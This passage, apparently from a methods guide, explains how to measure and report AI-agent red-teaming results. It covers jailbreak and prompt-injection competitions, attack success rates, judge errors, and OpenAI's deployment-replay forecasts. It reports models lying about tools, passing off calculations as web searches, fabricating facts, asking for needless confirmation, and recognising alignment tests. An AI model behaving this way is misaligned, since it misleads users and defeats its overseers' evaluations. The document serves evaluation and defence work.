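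But testers have to judge what is hard for the agent, and they may go by what is hard for people or what would do the most damage. Tests of safeguards on AI models show how misleading this can be. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI's testers needed five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Biological misuse is among the best defended categories because it is among the most dangerous. Anyone who tested it first and assumed that milder categories were at least as safe would have been wrong.

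Safeguards also vary within categories. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that some malicious requests got a direct answer without any jailbreak, even in categories where the safeguards blocked other requests. Testers also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

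The payments agent could have the same kind of gap. Its developers may have trained it thoroughly on forged invoices but never on two suppliers with similar names. Suppose it now fails on 0.1% of forged invoices and 1% of routine payments. A tester who runs about 3,000 forged invoices without a failure will get an upper bound of 0.1%, which is a tenth of the failure rate in routine work.

A clean result can't show whether the traps were harder than ordinary emails, because when nothing fails, both look equally easy. The tester could run both on an older version of the agent. If that version fails on 12 of 40 traps and one of 40 ordinary emails, the traps were harder, at least for that version. But the developers may have used those same traps to train the new version, so they could now be the easiest emails it receives. Keeping some traps hidden from the developers helps. A more direct solution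 is to also test a random sample of ordinary work, which removes the need to argue that the traps were harder.

### How many flaws remain

When testers do find some flaws, they can use those flaws to estimate how many they missed. One method, capture–recapture, comes from the study of wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a new catch are marked.

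Suppose Ana and Ben search the payments agent separately. Ana finds 10 flaws and Ben finds 8, and 4 of these are on both lists, so together they have found 14. Ben found 4 of Ana's 10, or 40%. If he also found 40% of all the flaws, his 8 are 40% of 20, which leaves 6 that neither of them found. In general, with n₁ and n₂ flaws on the two lists and m on both,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. One more shared flaw would lower it to 16, and one fewer would raise it to 27. A standard correction for small counts gives about 19, with a standard error of about 4. The estimate also depends on what Ana and Ben count as the same flaw. If Ana reports that the agent pays forged invoices and Ben reports that it accepts changed bank details, they have to agree whether these are one flaw or two.

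The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If Ana and Ben share notes, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, so that Ana tries emails and Ben tries web pages, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

It also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose an agent has 10 obvious flaws and 90 obscure ones, and each tester has an 80% chance of finding any given obvious flaw and a 2% chance of finding any given obscure one. On average, Ana and Ben each find about 10 flaws, including about 6 that both find. The formula then gives a total of about 15. Since they have found about 13 between them, they will conclude that about two are left, when there are about 87.

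Testers who know only that some flaws are easier to find than others should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. If Ana and Ben both find nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no estimate.

### Counting what turned up only once

The Good–Turing estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next run will show something new. If f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n runs, then

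chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ f₁ / n.

To see why, take any one of the n runs and imagine that it came last. It would have shown something new only if no other run was of the same type. This is true of f₁/n of the runs.

Suppose a tester samples 200 runs of the payments agent at random and sees nine failures. Five involve forged invoices, two are duplicate payments, and the other two are each of a type seen only once. The failure rate is 4.5%, and the estimated chance of a new type of failure in the next run is 2/200, or 1%. So if the company fixed all four known types, it should still expect about one run in 100 to fail. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two observations, but it is more useful than assuming the fixes eliminated all failures.

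If a tester counts only types of failure and finds none, f₁ is zero, and so is the estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the method to campaigns that find no vulnerabilities by counting harmless behaviour as well. Böhme compares a tester to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest. Each type of program behaviour, such as a path through the code, is a species, and so is a bug. The chance that the next input triggers a new bug can't be greater than the chance that it triggers new behaviour of any kind. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species a tester has seen are a guide to the ones not yet seen.

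The payments tester could group 20 clean runs by the order in which the agent used its tools. If nine orders occurred only once each, there is about a 45% chance that the next run will show a new order. As an upper limit on the failure rate, 45% is looser than the 13.9% that the zero-failure bound would give if the runs were a random sample. But it shows that the agent is still doing new things and that stopping after 20 runs would be too early.

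The sorting also has to be fine enough to separate failures from successes. An agent may use the same tools in the same order to pay a forged invoice as to pay a genuine one, so sorting by tool order would group the two together. If all 20 runs follow one order, f₁/n is zero, but 20 clean runs don't come close to showing that failures are impossible.

Dependence between behaviours causes errors in the other direction. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program whose 100th run enters a rarely used part of the code and touches about 1,000 new pieces of it. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n from 0.04 to more than 10, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. Three of the first 100 runs do, so the estimate is 0.03. An agent that opens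 an unfamiliar website would cause the same problem for a tester who counted each new page and button separately.

Lee and Böhme's correction reduced the typical error to a fifth in tests on eight programs, but the corrected figure was still a loose upper limit on the risk of bugs. In four programs whose bugs the researchers could count, the ordinary Good–Turing figure overstated the remaining risk by factors of about 100 to 3,600, and the corrected one by factors of about 40 to 350. Most new behaviour is harmless, so a test is much more likely to show new behaviour than to find a bug.

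### When each test learns from the last

Overstating the risk wastes time, but it errs on the side of caution. When the search adapts, the same estimates can greatly understate the risk.

Many modern fuzzers adapt by keeping any input that reaches new code and altering the kept inputs to create more. Their inputs are therefore not independent draws from a fixed distribution, a problem Liyanage, Lee and colleagues call adaptive bias in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*. At first this did not seem to matter much. Böhme tested several estimators on six programs with an adaptive fuzzer, using 8.2 months of running time in total, and found that their errors shrank as the number of inputs grew.

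Three years later, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk of an adaptive campaign. An engineer who uses them to decide when to stop may need to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reduce the risk to the estimated level.

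This happens because the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Suppose a bug appears only under a rare condition, and a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. Once the fuzzer has kept an input that meets the condition, each altered copy of that input might have a one-in-a-thousand chance. An estimate based on the whole campaign mostly reflects the earlier, less effective inputs, so it is too low for later inputs.

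Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators for this, but the problem has been hard to solve. When Lee and Böhme tested three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing, one underestimated the chance of new behaviour by a factor of at least 100 in every program, and about 2,600 on average. The other two typically overestimated it, by factors of about 70 and 33.

A human red team adapts more than a fuzzer does. By the twentieth hour, the testers know which requests the agent refuses and how it words its refusals, so they are more likely to succeed in that hour than in the first. If they divide the number of things they have seen only once by the number of attempts, they will probably underestimate what another day of work could uncover. The experiments with fuzzers don't show how large the error would be for agents, but they are a good reason not to publish this estimate as an upper limit.

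### Claims about effort

A more modest claim can avoid most of these problems. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that a security assessor estimate the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources will discover something the assessor missed. This ties the guarantee to a certain level of effort. When there is no reliable way to estimate the chance itself, testers can still report the effort:

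No failure found by these testers, with this access, effort and stopping rule.

For the payments agent, the full statement might be: "Two experienced testers each spent 40 hours trying to make version 3.1 send an unauthorised payment. They could email the user but could not see the agent's instructions. They had agreed to stop after 40 hours, and neither had succeeded by then." This is narrower than the robustness claim that no skilled attacker could succeed in a week, and it would stay true even if a third tester succeeded.

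Each detail helps the reader judge whether the search resembles the attack they are worried about. A thief who has seen the agent's instructions has an advantage over the two testers. The stopping rule matters because testers who stop at a fixed hour may still have promising leads, while those who stop when nothing new is turning up have at least exhausted their current ideas. Fuzzing has rules of the second kind. Liyanage and colleagues give the example of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new code branches in 15 minutes.

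AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures effort in hours. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests about biological misuse, in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. If they had stopped testing the later system after six hours, they would have reported finding nothing, even though a universal jailbreak existed.

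There is only one time for each system, so the comparison depends partly on luck. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the experts had the same chance of success in every minute of work, breaking the later system would still take at least 42 times as long as breaking the earlier one in 1 case out of 43. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a second team's times would help to rule it out. There is other evidence that the later system was stronger, since the experts broke the earlier one with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new technique for the later one. The times apply only to these experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

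AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. Given that record, finding none in a few hours on a new system mostly suggests that the search was too short.

Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that cost an estimated $58 to develop worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

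FAR.AI calls this result "not a certificate of safety" because the testers used only a representative set of attacks and estimated prices for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is therefore the price of one search method, and a skilled attacker might pay much less.

The definition of success also matters when results seem to conflict. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model and brought it back at the end of the month with a new system for detecting jailbreaks. Four weeks later, FAR.AI reported that its search had found nothing. Both findings can be correct, because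 Amazon's jailbreak may not have worked on three-quarters of the requests in a domain, and the safeguards had changed between the two findings.

An effort claim can also go out of date even if the agent stays the same, because only the first attacker has to search for the technique. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, but it gets the maximum score as soon as someone posts it online.

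## When search results are reported as success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. If a red team attacks the payments agent 20 times and triggers two unauthorised payments, it might report a success rate of 10%. That rate depends not only on how readily the agent fails but also on who attacked, how many tries they had, what counted as a success and what the tester divided by. If the same team had also counted its 180 rough drafts as attempts, and none of them had worked, it would have reported 1% for the same agent.

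### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people spent up to a month trying to make AI agents break their own rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 60,000 succeeded. The 44 scenarios included a medical clerk with access to other patients' records. The competition produced several very different percentages.

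| Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|
| About 3.5% | Attempts that succeeded |
| 100% | Models that participants beat in every scenario |
| 20% to 60%, depending on the model | Scenarios in which one attack from a selected set succeeded |
| Nearly 100% for most models | Scenarios in which at least one of ten selected attacks succeeded |

The 3.5% is the chance that an attempt picked at random from the competition's log succeeded. The log includes first drafts, failed approaches and beginners' attempts. The leaderboard ranked people by unique breaks, so someone who had beaten a model in one scenario had little reason to do it again. Gray Swan (2025) lists five people who tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each. That is exactly 21 × 44, so each of them probably beat nearly every model in nearly every scenario. Their success rate per combination of model and scenario would be about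 95%.

The 100% success rate shows that none of these models could withstand a month of such attacks. It can't be used to rank the models, because they all have the same score.

The last two rows come from a benchmark. To build it, Zou and colleagues filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. Every attack had therefore worked at least once, so a high success rate is partly a result of the selection. But the attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, so selection doesn't explain all of their success. The benchmark estimates how well proven attacks work, which matters if a thief can copy one, but not how often a new attack works or how often users will encounter one.

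Zou and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for attacks sent directly to the agent and 27.1% for attacks hidden in material it reads. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.5%, so the 12.7% must be based on a different denominator or way of averaging.

### Attempts, submissions and successes

Gray Swan ran a later competition in which 13 models handled material that an attacker could tamper with. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts, and at least one succeeded against each model. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises the results in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

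Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes in their full analysis, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Participants could try an attack, look at what the agent did, and submit it for a verdict only if the result seemed promising. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

The scoring matters as much as the denominator. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those met the remaining criteria, giving the reported rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a reported rate of 0.5%, and the corresponding figures imply that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Claude's under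 the full criteria, but only about eight times Claude's if any harmful action counts. The payments company would probably prefer the looser criterion, since its customer has lost the money whether or not the agent mentions it.

The mix of scenarios also affects the overall figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 16.2% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, and 8.9% where it called software tools directly. Three other models could not process images, so their overall rates exclude the screen scenarios and are not directly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

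For all scenarios with software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow. But the competition's attempts all came from 464 people, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A different 464 people could easily have produced a rate outside the interval.

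Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment. They consider the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to target, advantages real attackers usually lack. This is reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but an expert could exceed an average taken over thousands of amateur drafts.

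### How repeated tries add up

An attacker often needs only one success. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attack attempt independently has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%), the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% in ten tries and 99.4% in 100. An attack success rate that allows 100 tries can therefore be close to 100% for an agent that resists 95% of individual attempts.

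Real tries are not independent. An email that failed once will often fail again for the same reason, and some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The table shows three imaginary agents with the same average success rate per try. It assumes that the attacker makes all the tries in one scenario, where the chance of success stays the same from try to try.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
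|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every scenario | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 9% in half the scenarios, 1% in the other half | 5% | 35% | 82% |
| 50% in one scenario in ten, 0% in the others | 5% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average attack success rate, repeated tries succeed most often against an agent that is equally vulnerable everywhere. Putting an average rate into the formula will therefore overstate what plain repetition can achieve when vulnerability varies. But if the attacker learns from each refusal, the chance of success may rise from try to try, and the true result can be higher than the formula's.

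Published results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that one model can have several success rates. The rates for one, ten and 100 tries come from a Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other rates come from Dziemian and colleagues.

| Success rate | What the attackers had |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | One attempt, averaged over the whole competition |
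| 2.5% | One try with each of 2,679 attacks that had beaten some model |
| 4.7% | One try with a strong attack from the Gray Swan benchmark |
| 33.6% | Ten tries on that benchmark |
| 35% | The whole competition, counting scenarios beaten at least once (13 of 37) |
| 63% | 100 tries on the Gray Swan benchmark |

If the tries on the Gray Swan benchmark were independent, a success rate of 4.7% per try would rise to 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 tries was 63%, which suggests that the attacks kept failing on the same hard cases. Someone who knew only the 63% and assumed independence would underestimate the success rate per try, calculating 1% instead of 4.7%.

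The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

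Attack success rates are much lower for later models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a newer Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more robust on this kind of external test than any of the company's earlier models. The "nearly 100%" figure from 2025 therefore no longer describes what known attacks can do to a leading model.

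Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Testers chose those scenarios, so the result gives no upper bound on how often attacks would succeed in other scenarios.

### The best of 392 against a single try

Researchers also use success rates to compare methods of attack, and they can easily give one method more chances than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one. Both targeted a model from Meta's Llama 2 family, which is now old, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on the model.

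The new method produced 392 responses to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 settings for how randomly the model chose its words. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the method succeeded if the judge accepted it. The rival method went through 500 rounds of preparation but produced only one response per request. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses is 98%. The study's figures therefore don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 chances too, using the different versions of each attack that it produces during preparation.

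Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well plain repetition works. An earlier study had compared 17 attack methods on a smaller Llama 2 model, counting a request as successful if any of about 50 tries worked. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests. They took the 160 requests from that study, left them undisguised, and sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. They used a slightly different judge, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but most of the 17 methods had scored below 60% on this model. If a method does no better than repetition, its whole score may come from the number of tries.

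A further experiment explains part of this. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per request at different levels of randomness in the model's choices. As randomness increased, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2, except at the most extreme settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes cancelled out in the average for one try, but over 49 tries even a small chance per try can produce a success.

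### Errors by the judge

Even with the same attacks and the same number of tries, a judge can make two equally safe agents look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, it labels 90% and 30% as successes. The expected reported success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. They differ because the judge misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second.

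False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose attacks on two versions of the payments agent both succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge detects every success. If it also flags 1% of the harmless runs of one version and 3% of the other's, the reported rates will be about 1.5% and 3.5%. This difference could arise just because one version writes longer explanations that cause more judging errors. False positives have a larger effect on scores that count the best of many tries. With a 1% false-positive rate, independent errors and 50 tries per scenario, the judge will report a success in about 39% of scenarios even if no attack ever works.

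Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a simple rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, Haiku's rate was 64% and Sonnet's was 36%.

If people check a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each agent, the tester can estimate both error rates and solve the formula for the true one:

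α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example with 46% and 60%, this gives 50% for both systems. It works poorly when the true rate is close to zero, because a small error in the FPR can then be larger than the rate itself. It is then better to check every reported success by hand, and for the payments agent, the bank ledger can confirm or rule out most of them.

### The same attack many times

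Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts against the payments agent. It uses one trick in 40 of them, and the trick works every time. A different trick works in one of the other 60. The success rate is 41%, but the team has found two flaws. If the company fixes only the flaw behind the first trick, the same 100 attempts will succeed 1% of the time, even though one of the two known flaws remains.

Removing exact copies doesn't solve this. Dziemian and colleagues deleted identical attacks on the same model and scenario, but changing a single character makes an attack count as different. Their largest group of near-identical successes contained 63 attacks by one person, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Whether to count these as one finding or 63 depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for the underlying weakness has one problem to investigate, while someone listing the scenarios at risk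 needs all 21.

A large collection of repeats can also mislead developers who train an agent on it. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which university researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. They then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's successful attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

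| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after training, for the worst of the three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

PISmith had twice the success rate but produced the weaker defence. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds something that works, it tends to reuse it with new wording. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so a tool could pass them with irrelevant text.

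A difference of 19 to 11 could be chance, and the researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. As Zorz reports, they also built a system that rewards an attack tool for finding a new kind of attack. Ready-made attacks succeeded against agents trained with this system less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks. A vendor that quoted only the 0.5% would be giving an accurate figure, but only for a very weak attacker.

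A report on a red-team exercise should therefore give the number of distinct kinds of attack as well as the number of successes, and explain how the testers decided whether two attacks were the same kind.

### Comparisons that hold up

Success rates can still be used to compare two agents if the attackers, their budget and the scoring are the same for both. Replaying a fixed set of attacks is one way to do this. Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 selected attacks against all 13 models from the competition, though three models skipped the attacks that required images. Claude Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to beat in the competition by a wide margin, but in the replay 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The competition measured how easily people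 found attacks that worked on each model, while the replay measured what share of the collected attacks worked on it.

Replaying a set of attacks favours models that weren't used to create the set. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, had an attack success rate of 16%, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but the set included attacks chosen because they had worked on the older one. The comparison would be fairer without any of the attacks that participants developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

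Fixed attacks also lose their value once developers have seen them. Gray Swan gave the full set of attacks to the laboratories that sponsored the 2025 competition. TechFeed reports that Anthropic later dropped the benchmark based on that competition because its models were close to the best possible score. If only one of two developers has trained on the attacks, replaying them compares the developers' training data as well as their agents.

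The alternative is to run a new search with equal effort. In the competition with 13 models, participants didn't know which model was which, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. Participants could still choose where to spend their time, so the number of attempts varied from model to model. This variation could hardly explain the gap between 0.5% for Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could more easily explain the gap between 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, since a few skilled people could account for that difference.

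The payments company can run a small comparison to find out whether version 3.2 of its agent resists attacks better than version 3.1. It can give the same testers both versions under random labels and allow 50 attempts per scenario on each. Half the testers should start with each version, because they will use what they learn from the first version on the second. Whoever judges the runs shouldn't know which version produced them.

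Suppose the testers try 30 scenarios and beat only version 3.1 in ten, only version 3.2 in two, both in two and neither in 16. If the versions were equally hard to attack and the scenarios were independent, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur 3.9% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that version 3.2 is harder for these testers to beat within 50 attempts. It doesn't show that unauthorised payments will fall from 12 in 30 to 4 in 30, or to any other rate, once customers use the new version.

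Which agent is safer can also depend on how many tries an attacker gets. If attacks on agent A succeed 3% of the time in every scenario, and attacks on agent B succeed half the time in one scenario in ten and never in the rest, then A is safer against a single try, which succeeds 3% of the time on average against A and 5% against B. But after 100 independent tries per scenario, attackers will have succeeded at least once in 95% of scenarios against A and only 10% against B. Publishing the success rate for several numbers of tries, as Anthropic does, lets readers use the rate for the number closest to what they expect an attacker to make.

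According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and current models for each round, so a lower attack success rate in August than in April could mean that the models had improved or that the scenarios were harder. If the organisers include at least one unchanged older model in every round as a common reference, changes in the success rate against it will show how much the attackers and scenarios have changed.

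## After a failure is found: measuring how often it happens

Suppose the payments tester has found a forged invoice that the agent pays in about 30% of reruns from the same starting point. The company wants to know how many unauthorised payments to expect once customers use the agent. Anthropic's Bloom can measure how often a behaviour occurs across many generated scenarios, but the company needs to know how often it occurs in the scenarios its customers bring.

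A developer can estimate how often a failure happens by replaying past traffic with the new agent, or by counting failures in real sessions after release. Failures too rare to appear in either require statistical methods that get more information from each run but need stronger assumptions. The original search still helps because it provides the description a judge needs to look for the failure, but the count excludes the runs that found it.

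### Replaying past traffic with a new model

OpenAI tests new models before release by having them answer messages that users sent to an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
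2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list of known ones.
4. Have a judge model check each reply for the behaviours on the list, and use the share of replies that show each one as the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, have the same judge check a sample of the new model's real replies, to see how far off each forecast was.

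Let D(h) be how often a conversation h comes up in use, and f(h) the chance that the new model misbehaves in its next reply. The rate to forecast is

rate = Σ D(h) × f(h), summed over all conversations.

The simulation takes D from the old model's users and measures f on a copy of the production system. It therefore assumes that people will have similar conversations with the new model and that the copy works like the original.

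The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026 and involved four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, so the results don't cover those uses. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and false claims of having finished a task.

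The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they froze revised forecasts, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The outcomes could not influence the revised forecasts, even though the model was already in use. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team reconstructed forecasts after the fact.

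### How accurate the forecasts were

To predict which problems will get better or worse with a release, OpenAI usually uses deliberately difficult prompts, which it collects from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Such prompts exist for nine of the 20 behaviours, all nine of which are types of forbidden content. Three releases give 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right about the direction in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

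The gap between the simulation and the difficult prompts comes from only a few cases. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed involve extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremist-content prompts, so these prompts could not predict any change, although the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without extremist content, the simulation predicted nine of the ten remaining changes and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

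OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
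| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simplest alternative to the simulation is to forecast no change. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and it did no better overall on the score that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate that score. The simulation did much better than the no-change forecast on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These differences roughly cancelled out, and the simulation's error on calculator hacking made its overall score the worse of the two. An earlier version of the analysis looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20) because of a copying error, which Williams and colleagues found and corrected, that gave the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268.

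Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only behaviours for which a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor. Nobody can identify these behaviours before the release.

In calculator hacking, the model does a sum in its browser tool and presents it as a web search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

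To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real traffic. This makes D correct, so any remaining error comes from f, because the simulation differs from the production system. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the differences came from the software it used to generate replies, which it has since fixed, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix was enough.

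Replayed traffic can also reveal behaviours that nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have caught it before release, though the team already knew about the problem when it ran that search. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the search catching any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the main evidence that it does is the calculator hacking case.

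OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. OpenAI therefore keeps red-teaming as a separate part of its safety review.

### When the model recognises a test

A model is also less likely to detect a test when it is given a replayed real conversation rather than an invented scenario. If it does detect the test, it may behave differently, and its failure rate in the test is then a poor guide to its failure rate in use.

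Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, simulated traffic and ordinary tests in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how others might oversee or grade it.

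| | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Tests for scheming | SWE-Bench (coding tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

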